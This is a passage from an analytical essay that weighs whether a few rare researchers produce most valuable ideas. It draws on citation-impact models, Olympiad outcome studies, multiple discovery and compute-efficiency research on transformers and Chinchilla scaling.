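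Janosov and colleagues applied the same model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science, using records of over four million people. They measured impact by counting ratings for films and books, plays for songs, and citations over ten years for papers. In every field, luck accounted for slightly more than half of the variation. Its share ranged from 51% for classical and hip-hop musicians to about 55% for space scientists and astronomers. Theoretical computer science was near the bottom at 52%.

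The near-agreement between such different fields offers only limited reassurance, because estimates for the same field can differ widely. The fitted values for physics in Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra's 2019 preprint imply that luck's share is 54%, compared with 82% in the earlier study. The preprint's values for psychology, which is not among the 28 fields, imply 73%. The choice of data and fitting method evidently matters more than the choice of field. Janosov and colleagues required only ten papers per scientist, so their sample may include a wider range of people, which would raise the variance of *Q*. That would not explain why their variance for *p* is only half as large.

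The table repeats the calculation with both sets of values for physics. "High-*Q*" again means two standard deviations above average.

| | Sinatra and colleagues | Janosov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of log *p* | 0.93 | 0.454 |
| Variance of log *Q* | 0.21 | 0.383 |
| Luck's share of the variation | 82% | 54% |
| Chance that a median scientist's paper is in the top 1% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
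| Chance that a high-*Q* scientist's paper is in the top 1% | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| High-*Q* advantage for a top-1% paper | 10 times | about 120 times |
| High-*Q* advantage for a top-0.1% paper | 22 times | about 670 times |
| Share of top-1% papers from scientists with below-median *Q* | about 10% | about 1% |

The two estimates differ moderately on luck's share but greatly on who writes the top papers. Scientists in the lower half write a tenth of the top-1% papers on the earlier estimate and almost none on the later one. The earlier figure is hard to reconcile with a strict version of premise 2. The advantage also grows as the papers become rarer, which fits the sceptic's view that ability matters most for the best ideas. The figures for the top 0.1% are less reliable, because they depend on the lognormal curve holding far into the tail.

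Sinatra and colleagues conclude that writing more papers cannot make up for a low *Q*. In their example, a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, and doubling the number of papers adds only seven. With a *Q* of 10, the best paper gets about 250 citations, and doubling adds more than 50. Both increases, however, are about a fifth of the original citation count.

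Many extra attempts can make up for a lower *Q*. By the earlier estimate, a median scientist would need to write over 2,000 papers to expect their most cited paper to match the most cited of a high-*Q* scientist's 100 papers. An AI system could make up for a low *Q* this way only if testing each attempt required few enough resources.

Another limit of the Q-model that bears on premise 2 is that *p* includes everything that differs between one scientist's papers. Some of that isn't luck, because a physicist may know that one paper is a major result and another is a minor follow-up. Luck's true share could therefore be below 82%, or even below 54%. Research taste affects both parameters, since being generally good at choosing problems raises *Q* and making one unusually good choice raises *p*.

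The second limit is that *Q* measures consistency, while premise 2 is about exceptional ideas. If one of a physicist's 50 papers has 1,000 citations instead of 10, the estimate of *Q* rises by less than 10%. Somebody with a special gift for rare breakthroughs and an otherwise ordinary record would therefore have an ordinary *Q*. Sinatra and colleagues did find that when they divided citations by *Q*, the distributions for different scientists fell on a single curve, which suggests that nobody has an unusually long tail. But most scientists write too few papers to plot individually, so the researchers pooled people with the same *Q*. Pooling could hide a few scientists who are more erratic and occasionally brilliant.

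### Simkin's objections

Simkin accepts that some scientists repeatedly write highly cited papers but doubts that talent is the reason. In the simulation described in the previous section, all scientists are equally talented, but reputation and chance still produce distributions of *Q* and *p* broadly similar to the real ones.

This shows that reputation could produce differences in *Q*, but is weaker evidence that it does. In the simulation, all of a scientist's papers appear at once and then collect citations for ten years, so the model can't be checked against the random-impact rule or the stability of *Q* between the first and second halves of a career. Simkin also added a rule that a tenth of citations are self-citations, because the results without it didn't match the data well.

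Simkin also objects that *Q* is a poor guide to scientific merit. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020), he compared the physicists' *Q* with their Nobel Prizes. He estimated from the published graphs that the sample included 25 laureates, only five of whom were among the 25 physicists with the highest *Q*. He calculated a correlation of 0.19 and concluded that any ability behind a high *Q* is more likely to be in marketing than in producing better work.

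A year later he withdrew that figure. The first method gave every physicist a score of 1 or 0 for winning a Nobel Prize and a score of 1 or 0 for being in the top 25 by *Q*. The correlation between such scores can be low even when the underlying qualities are closely related, because somebody ranked 26th counts the same as somebody ranked last. Simkin (2021), in *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize*, assumed instead that the Nobel committee's opinion of physicists varies continuously, and that the laureates are those above a high threshold. The correlation between that opinion and *Q* that best explained where the laureates ranked was 0.65, with a 95% probability of being between 0.54 and 0.74.

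The raw numbers fit the higher figure better. If *Q* had nothing to do with Nobel Prizes, the top 25 scientists by *Q* would include about 0.2 laureates on average, but they included five. By Simkin's own calculation, all 25 laureates were in roughly the top quarter by *Q*.

Squaring the correlation of 0.65 gives 0.42, so if the committee judged talent perfectly, talent would account for 42% of the variation in log *Q* and other factors for 58%. Simkin therefore maintains that *Q* depends mostly on factors other than talent. But the committee is not a perfect judge. Reputation may sway it, which would make the correlation overstate talent's role. The committee also rewards particular discoveries, and in the Q-model a great discovery needs a lucky draw as well as a high *Q*, which would make the correlation understate talent's role.

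Citations can also entirely fail to reflect ability. Simkin points out that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is not on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists.

### Ability measured before the career

Reputation can affect citations and prizes, so neither is a clean measure of ability. School tests avoid this problem because nobody has a scientific reputation at that age. These tests provide the best evidence for the sceptic's side.

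Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students on national teams attempt six very hard problems worth 42 points in total. In VoxEU's *Invisible geniuses*, they report that each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications later in life and 4.5% more citations. If the percentages compound, a contestant who scored ten points higher than another would be expected to have about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. High scorers were also more likely to earn a doctorate and to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

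All of these contestants were among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so the result is evidence against the idea that above some threshold of ability, only luck matters. But a difference of 55% is small compared with the differences between papers, the most cited of which have hundreds of times as many citations as the typical one.

In a later study of Olympiad medallists in several subjects, Agarwal and Gaule looked at major science prizes, which are closer to the exceptional ideas in premise 2. Roughly one in 50 mathematical Olympiad gold medallists had won such a prize, 40 times the rate for undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is a very strong association for a test taken in adolescence. Even so, the other 49 in 50 had not won one, and medallists from all the Olympiads made up only 5% of the winners of major science prizes (13% for prizes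 in mathematics). Some of the other winners never had the chance to compete, so the figures can't show how many of them would have done well.

The main confound is where contestants were born. According to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Featured Chart*, contestants from high-income countries were generally more likely to get a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from poorer countries with the same score. Opportunity therefore affects who turns ability into research. Richer countries may also offer better coaching, which would raise scores and make some of the effect of schooling look like an effect of talent. A medal can also help a contestant get into a leading university, which might improve their career even if they were no more able than the runner-up.

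The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, provides similar evidence. Its researchers gave a university entrance test to children of about 12 or 13 and have followed the high scorers ever since. In 2001, David Lubinski and colleagues reported on 320 participants whose mathematical or verbal reasoning put them in the top one in 10,000 for their age. These participants pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the rate in the general population.

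The comparison is less informative about research ideas than the Olympiad results are, because most people who earn a doctorate never make a major discovery. Its main confound is family background. Children usually entered the study through talent searches, which depend on a parent or teacher nominating them, and families that nominated a child may also have been better able to support a long education. Participants' scores also gave them access to advanced courses.

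Both studies show that measured ability predicts who goes into research, and the Olympiad study shows that it also predicts how well they do there. They provide less evidence about which ability matters. Olympiad problems have known solutions that a student can find in a few hours, but choosing a research problem that will turn out to matter requires research taste, which neither test measures.

### What a stable personal factor can contain

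Sinatra and colleagues describe *Q* as a scientist's sustained ability to publish high-impact papers, but they acknowledge they don't know where it comes from. Their mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected a scientist's education, institution or field. Anything that raises citations across all of a person's papers raises *Q*, including a famous name, good colleagues, steady funding or a habit of working on popular subjects.

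They found that removing any one collaborator from a scientist's record made little difference to *Q*, and that the model still worked after they divided the credit for each paper among its authors. A physicist's *Q* is therefore not usually due to one brilliant co-author. These tests don't exclude the influence of a strong laboratory, where any of a dozen colleagues might have helped. They also couldn't test the effect of funding, because their data didn't include grants.

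Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate lasting advantages from temporary ones. If one success temporarily helps the next, for instance by attracting attention, then works close together in a career should be more similar in impact than works far apart. Ability should make even distant works similar. They found that a lasting factor explained about 25% of the variation in the impact of software contributions. It accounted for only about a fifth of the similarity between neighbouring works, and the rest faded with distance. This split is sensitive to a gap in their records between 2020 and 2022. When they excluded measurements affected by the gap, the lasting factor's share of the similarity rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other.

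Ibrahim and Zaki interpret the lasting factor as a mixture of skill, visibility and position, because who somebody is and where they live affect how others judge their code on GitHub. They also compared the same programmers before and after ChatGPT's release. If the factor were mainly coding skill, and AI tools now supplied that skill to everyone, its importance should have fallen. They found no detectable change, but the comparison involved only 421 people, and the data were consistent with the factor's share of the variation rising or falling by up to 0.23.

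For premise 2, the stable factor *Q* rules out a pure lottery. Some scientists' odds of writing a paper in the top 1% are persistently higher than others', by a factor of ten or more, and the school tests make it likely that ability is part of the reason. But *Q* would be just as stable if their advantage came from permanent posts at well-funded laboratories. In that case, an AI system with ordinary talent could be given the same equipment, data and colleagues as the most successful scientists. If the advantage came from a rare talent, an AI system that lacked it would stay behind until somebody built a better one.

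## Timing and independent discovery

Career records show which scientists had the best ideas, but not what would have happened if those scientists had chosen another profession. Multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same finding, is evidence about that. If nobody has an idea for centuries and then several teams have it within a few months, something the teams shared has probably changed, such as the knowledge or tools available to them. In that case, the idea's timing depended more on the state of knowledge than on any one person, and without the first team the idea would have come only slightly later.

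### The case for inevitability

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on a single inventor. In a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes in *What Technology Wants*, they noted that at least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway, and asked whether it wasn't inevitable given railways and electric motors. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison.

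The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, when, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, he held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so singletons, which only one person ever made, are the ones that need special explanation. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries, for instance, remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Most discoveries may look like singletons only because publication stops everyone else from continuing to work on them.

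Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a genius is equivalent to many less talented scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. If he was right, rare ability makes valuable ideas come sooner, but enough people of lesser ability could eventually find them too, which would weaken premise 2.

### What chance predicts

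The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton asked whether chance alone could produce the historical pattern of multiples. If an average of λ people independently reach each idea, and their successes don't affect one another, the number who reach a given idea follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* discoverers is e^(−λ) × λᵏ / *k*!. The table gives the results for four values of λ.

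| Average discoverers per idea (λ) | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Two or more find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% |

If ideas have an average of one discoverer each, 26% are discovered more than once and 37% are never discovered. Discovery becomes close to inevitable only when the average is around five. Many good ideas could therefore go undiscovered even when the list of multiple discoveries is long.

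Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, reports on multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. In both Merton's collection and Ogburn and Thomas's, the Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in the number of discoverers per multiple. He concluded that the probability of discovery is low enough to produce a large proportion of failures, and that luck matters so much that the "great genius" theory is no more tenable than the theory that discoveries are inevitable. In a second study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance was again the best-supported explanation, followed by the spirit of the times.

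The estimated number of ideas that nobody found is less secure than the fit to the multiples. Lists of multiples include only ideas that at least two people found, so the estimate has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve, and models that fit the multiples equally well can give different estimates.

The Poisson fit is also disputed. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four collections of multiples, including Merton's 264 and a later set of 1,434 that Simonton assembled. Each had a long tail, with more discoveries made independently by many people than a Poisson distribution predicts. One would expect a long tail if some ideas attracted many more researchers than others. For example, ten of 100 possible ideas might attract enough effort to average five discoverers each, while the other 90 average only 0.1. About ten ideas would then become multiples, nearly all of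 them from the popular ten, and more than 80 would go undiscovered. If the same total effort were spread evenly, only about 55 would go undiscovered.

### How often it happens

Lists of famous cases show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often, because nobody compiled them from a complete set of ideas. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that give better estimates. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians and natural scientists. Of those who answered, 63% said that another researcher had anticipated their work at least once. But only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project, which implies about 2.5% per project if the average project was half finished.

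Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and similar molecules, has unusually good records. Researchers deposit almost every protein structure in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to identify when two teams had been working on the same protein without knowing each other's results. They found this for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

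Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long a discovery would be delayed if its discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54–67%, so on these numbers most research is far from inevitable.

The ideas that matter for premise 1 aren't typical research, though. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years on average, compared with 17 for the others. They also predicted each protein's importance from facts that were available before anyone began work on it, and found that the most promising proteins attracted far more teams. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12%. (The 10% is Clancy's illustration, not a measurement.)

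Clancy concludes that important ideas have many potential discoverers when their importance is clear beforehand. The ideas that depend on a single person are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few researchers look for them. This leaves a role for research taste, since a researcher who could recognise such ideas early would have little competition.

### What counts as the same discovery

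Estimates of how common multiples are also depend on how similar two findings must be. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other scientists often cite together in the same brackets, reasoning that authors do this when two papers support the same point. As Clancy describes it, his method found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The paired papers had similar texts and close publication dates, and many appeared back to back in the same journal issue. The method can't give a rate of multiple discovery, because it only counts pairs in which each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers with available full text cite both together. Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that some of these paper twins are more alike than others.

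Another automated method produced many false positives when checked. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identified 18,417 papers as possible simultaneous discoveries, and its researchers examined 80 with more than 300 citations. Only 34 were independent discoveries. In 30 other cases, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers.

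Li and colleagues use a looser definition. They count highly cited papers as a multiple when several displace the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cite the new paper without citing the work it built on. This definition doesn't require the discoverers to have worked at the same time or without knowledge of each other. Li and colleagues include the structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished X-ray results before they completed their model. Li and colleagues' claim that breakthroughs are inevitable therefore goes well beyond their data.

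Independent discovery occurs even under a strict definition. *Re-inventing Willis* counts a mathematical model as rediscovered only if somebody reached the same result in the same way, and finds that nearly every model it covers had at least two discoverers. The discoveries were often decades apart. Bienaymé and Cournot described branching processes, which model how family names die out, in the 1840s. Galton and Watson rediscovered them in the 1870s, as did Fisher in 1922.

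### Rare ability can still produce multiples

Even a genuine multiple shows only that the ability to make the discovery was not unique. The ability could still have been rare, which is all that premise 2 requires. Suppose a field has 5,000 researchers, and one in a thousand is capable of a particular idea. If everyone capable of it succeeds, the idea has five discoverers on average, and the Poisson formula gives a 96% chance of at least two, even though 99.9% of the field could not have had the idea. An AI system with the ability of a typical researcher in that field could not have had it either.

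Who the other discoverers were therefore matters as much as how many there were. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both discovered calculus, but both were exceptional mathematicians, so this is little evidence that calculus was easy. Merton himself pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) also describes critics who object that the theory doesn't explain discoveries made only once, or the education, focus and passion that discoverers bring to their work.

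### What the first team gains

When two teams have the same idea, credit may go mostly to the one that publishes first. This would make success look more concentrated than ability. Hill and Stein measured the effect by comparing papers from teams that worked on the same protein. Clancy reports that most scooped teams still published, and that their papers received about 20% fewer citations than the winners' papers. At that rate, if the winner's paper gets 100 citations, the other gets 80, and the winner has 56% of the total. The loss was larger when the second paper came out much later.

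Being first by a short time therefore can't explain much of the inequality in citations, though an early lead could still grow through cumulative advantage. The estimate covers only teams that finished their work before learning of the competition. Researchers who abandon a project because someone else has published get no credit for it and don't appear in the comparison.

Bikard notes that several teams can share scientific credit for the same discovery, but that the patent system doesn't allow this. Priority may therefore explain more of the concentration in patent income than in citations. It explains none of the concentration in training compute saved, because the amount saved doesn't depend on who gets the credit.

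### The transformer

Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, in June 2017. Its main components had appeared over the preceding three years, although it is the usual example of a single idea that changed AI.

In 2014, neural translation systems read a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a single list of numbers, which a second network turned into a translation. This compression lost detail in long sentences. That September, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced a mechanism now called attention. Before producing each word, the network scores every word of the original sentence for relevance and takes an average weighted by those scores, so it no longer relies on one compressed summary. Within two months, groups at Facebook and DeepMind published networks that retrieved items from a memory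 in a similar way.

In 2016 several researchers used self-attention, which applies attention within a single sentence so that each word's representation draws on the words around it. The Google team then removed the part of the network that read words in order and relied on attention throughout. During training, the new network could process all the words of a sentence at once, which suited chips that do many calculations in parallel.

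According to a note in the 2017 paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the sequential part with self-attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed several of the mechanisms that made attention work well. A month earlier, a team at Facebook had published a translation system that also removed sequential reading, but replaced it with filters that each process a short run of neighbouring words. Two large laboratories were evidently working on the same problem at the same time, though only the self-attention solution lasted.

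People who follow AI research disagree about whether the transformer was one leap or several steps. Those who call it a leap argue that nobody could have reached it by gradually adjusting the older networks, because it discards the part they were built on. They think important technologies usually come from combining insights from outside the leading approach, and that the next major advance in AI will too. Their opponents reply that attention, self-attention and the shortcut connections that make deep networks trainable all existed before the transformer. They add that scores on a standard test of text prediction improved at roughly the same rate before and after the transformer appeared in 2017. At most the pace changed somewhat, and even that may be because people changed how they measured it.

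The two sides are partly discussing different things, because a radical change of design can leave almost no mark on a graph of performance. A new design usually replaces an old one when it becomes slightly better, so the smooth graph doesn't show that the idea was easy to have. The dates are more informative. Shortcut connections appeared in 2015 and layer normalization, which also keeps training stable, in July 2016. The transformer followed within a year. If it required an insight that almost nobody could have had, its components would probably have been available for much longer before somebody combined them.

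The transformer can therefore count as one very valuable idea or as several ideas by different people. Neither count shows that these people had ordinary ability, since many were already successful researchers at leading institutions.

### Reasoning models

The training method behind reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, spread even faster. Developers give a language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems. The model attempts each problem many times, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the kinds of working that led to correct answers.

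OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and said that its performance improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but did not publish the method. In November the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, trained partly by what its developers called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, each published a report describing reasoning models trained in this way. DeepSeek began one experiment without any human-written examples of reasoning and rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the required format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Both companies concluded that more complicated methods, such as scoring every step of the working, were unnecessary.

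Others quickly followed OpenAI in training models like o1, which suggests that the method took no ability unique to OpenAI, although Lambert treats o1's training as a special kind of idea. But their work was not independent discovery in Merton's sense, because after September 2024 everybody knew that large-scale reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoner, and knowing that a problem has a solution removes much of the risk in looking for one. The strongest evidence of independence is that DeepSeek and Moonshot arrived at similar simple methods without having seen each other's reports.

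Stronger models can explain why the method succeeded when it did. By 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google had already trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning of this kind works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If its chance of solving a problem is one in 10,000, then 64 attempts produce a correct answer less than 1% of the time, and there is almost nothing to reinforce. If the chance is one in 20, at least one of 64 attempts is correct 96% of the time. A method that fails with a weak model can therefore work well with a stronger one, without any new insight. Several laboratories had strong enough models by 2024.

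### Ideas that arrived late

Ideas that were possible for years before anyone had them are better evidence for rare insight. For example, Amodei cites the 25 years that biologists took to turn CRISPR into a gene-editing tool. Other examples come from periods when politics divided the scientific community, because researchers on one side could not simply read what the other had found.

Clancy reports that during the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%. The topics of papers on the two sides became less similar each year until the war ended. If the state of knowledge alone determined what people discovered next, the two sides should have kept working on much the same things.

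The Cold War interrupted contact between American and Soviet mathematicians for longer. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. This is better evidence of difficulty than most delays, because it includes people who tried and failed. But the Americans may have lacked decades of accumulated work rather than talent. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school that attracted some of the best young mathematicians for 40 years, including Vladimir Arnold. The Soviet lead could be due to these exceptional people, the school they worked in, or both.

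Some important results did appear in both the Soviet Union and the West. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty 2014) lists Cook's theorem, a founding result in the theory of which problems computers can solve efficiently, as a simultaneous discovery. Stephen Cook discovered it in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow. Clancy suggests checking how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never left the country had a Western counterpart. That would be a much better test than anecdotes about results that did or did not have one.

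AI has also had delays. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that large language models solve more problems when the prompt includes worked examples with the reasoning written out. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, requires no new training, so outside developers could have tried it on GPT-3 from mid-2020, when they first had access. Some users noticed within the first year that asking for intermediate steps helped with arithmetic. The delay was therefore in recognising how general and valuable the technique was, which is closer to research taste than to invention.

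Delayed ideas are as easy to select in hindsight as multiples. If every important idea had Clancy's 10% chance of discovery each year, about 12 in 100 would take more than 20 years to appear and about 7 would take more than 25, even with no differences in ability. Chance alone would therefore produce a few famous delays. Such delays support premise 2 only if they are more common than this, or if many capable people were looking for the idea all along.

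## Compute, data and being first to try at scale

An idea can also arrive late because nobody yet had the resources to test it, or because the tests people could run made it look unimportant. The best evidence about this comes from language-model training, where researchers can measure a method's value by the compute it saves. One estimate, based on hundreds of published models, is that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find out which methods were responsible (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

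### Many small gains

Gundlach and colleagues define a training method as everything except the amount of compute, including the design of the network and how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Earlier estimates usually treated a method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed, as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with the amount of compute, *C*, so that a method could save half the compute in a small training run and 99% in a large one. A method whose gain changes in this way is a scale-dependent improvement.

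They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They took a very small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and swapped modern components for older ones. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss (how badly it predicts text). It needed 1.44 times as much compute with an older way of encoding the positions of words, 1.17 times as much with an older activation function, and 1.87 times as much with the normalization step in its older position. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the model adjusts, made a difference of less than 5%.

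Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55, but a transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. The separate gains overstate the total because removing one part from a system designed around it exaggerates how much that part contributed. Even after allowing for better data and other methods they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

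### Two large ones

They then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. They trained each at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce its loss to zero, and they subtracted an estimate of the lowest possible loss from each result. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

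The gap widens because the transformer improves faster as compute increases. Its remaining loss fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.093), and the LSTM's in proportion to *C*^(−0.067). The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies that ratio by about 2.4.

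Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of a large 2023 training run, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (single arithmetic operations). At that scale they could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rebalancing, which changed how developers divide compute between model size and data, contributed a factor of 3.7.

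Since the gains multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is to add their logarithms.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows add up to 3.12, which is 88% of 3.53. This strongly supports premise 1 in the field that matters most here, although "the transformer" combines several ideas that different people had between 2014 and 2017.

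The percentages are more reliable than the total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that scale dependence might change with scale. The extrapolation is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their earlier abstract gave the total as 6,930, about twice the current figure. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

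The result also depends on the baseline, a plain single-layer LSTM without later improvements to the design. Researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The study also covers only pre-training and relies on other people's estimates for data. Epoch AI points out that AI capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

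### An improvement that small tests cannot show

Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training data is the clearest case of an idea whose value depends on who can afford to test it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model about 29 times as large but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that model and data should grow equally, by about ten times each for the same increase in compute. To test the new rule, they trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on over four times as much text. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and performed better.

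Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the new rule saves. It gives the following values.

| Compute used under the old rule (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain of the new rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

The formula assumes that the new rule is exactly right and that developers would otherwise have followed the old one, which is uncertain for many models. But it shows why access to compute matters. Suppose two equally able researchers both suspect that the old rule is wrong. The one with 10¹⁹ FLOP for each training run finds no difference and drops the idea, while the one with 10²³ FLOP finds a sevenfold saving and becomes famous. Judged by their records, the second would seem far more able, even though they differed only in how much compute they had.

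This weakens the step from premise 1 to premise 2. When an idea's benefit grows with scale, part of its measured value goes to whoever could pay for the large test, and part appears only later, when other people spend more. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the second effect with a series of transformers that use the same methods but ever more compute. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of two.

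The transformer fits this pattern less well. Its advantage grew with scale, but a tiny experiment already showed an eightfold saving, which somebody with a small budget could have noticed. Scale dependence therefore helps explain why the transformer became so valuable, but not why one team found it and others didn't.

More compute can also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would by then beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it, but in a small experiment, better tuning of a rival method can hide a 20% gain. On this view, spotting a scale-dependent idea takes less research taste as compute budgets rise, so the idea's cognitive difficulty falls too. The laboratory that first reaches a new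 level of compute has the first chance to find the ideas that become easy to recognise at that scale.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, may be another example. Gundlach and colleagues treat them as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that found gains growing with compute, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ too much to settle the size of the effect, but if either study is right, the share of progress due to scale-dependent ideas is higher than 88%.

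### What past ideas cost to test

If a shortage of compute usually kept people from having valuable ideas, the experiments behind those ideas should have used a lot of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this for 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

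The amount of computation required varied enormously. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to know that the answer would be the same. Several of those nine still required many chips, because they were methods for spreading a training run across them. One needed the equivalent of nearly 500 Nvidia H100s.

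Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He wanted to know whether governments could slow AI research by limiting compute, but the result is also good evidence that resources alone don't explain who has valuable ideas. Many universities and companies could have paid for the transformer experiments.

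The figures understate the compute required, since they leave out failed experiments and unpublished earlier work. A team that tries 50 designs and publishes one needs far more compute than the published design alone. But researchers with less compute might have reached the same results. By the formula above, somebody who already suspected that the old rule was wrong could have seen a 1.8-fold saving in compute at 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of what the Chinchilla experiments used.

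The cost of the necessary compute is also rising. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the typical innovation of this kind to require about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, 25,000 times as much as the transformer paper. Only seven of the 36 innovations on the list came from academic researchers. Companies may have produced most of the others because they had more compute, because they had hired many of the most capable people, or because developers tend to adopt and cite their own company's work. We can't separate these explanations using the list.

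### The right hardware

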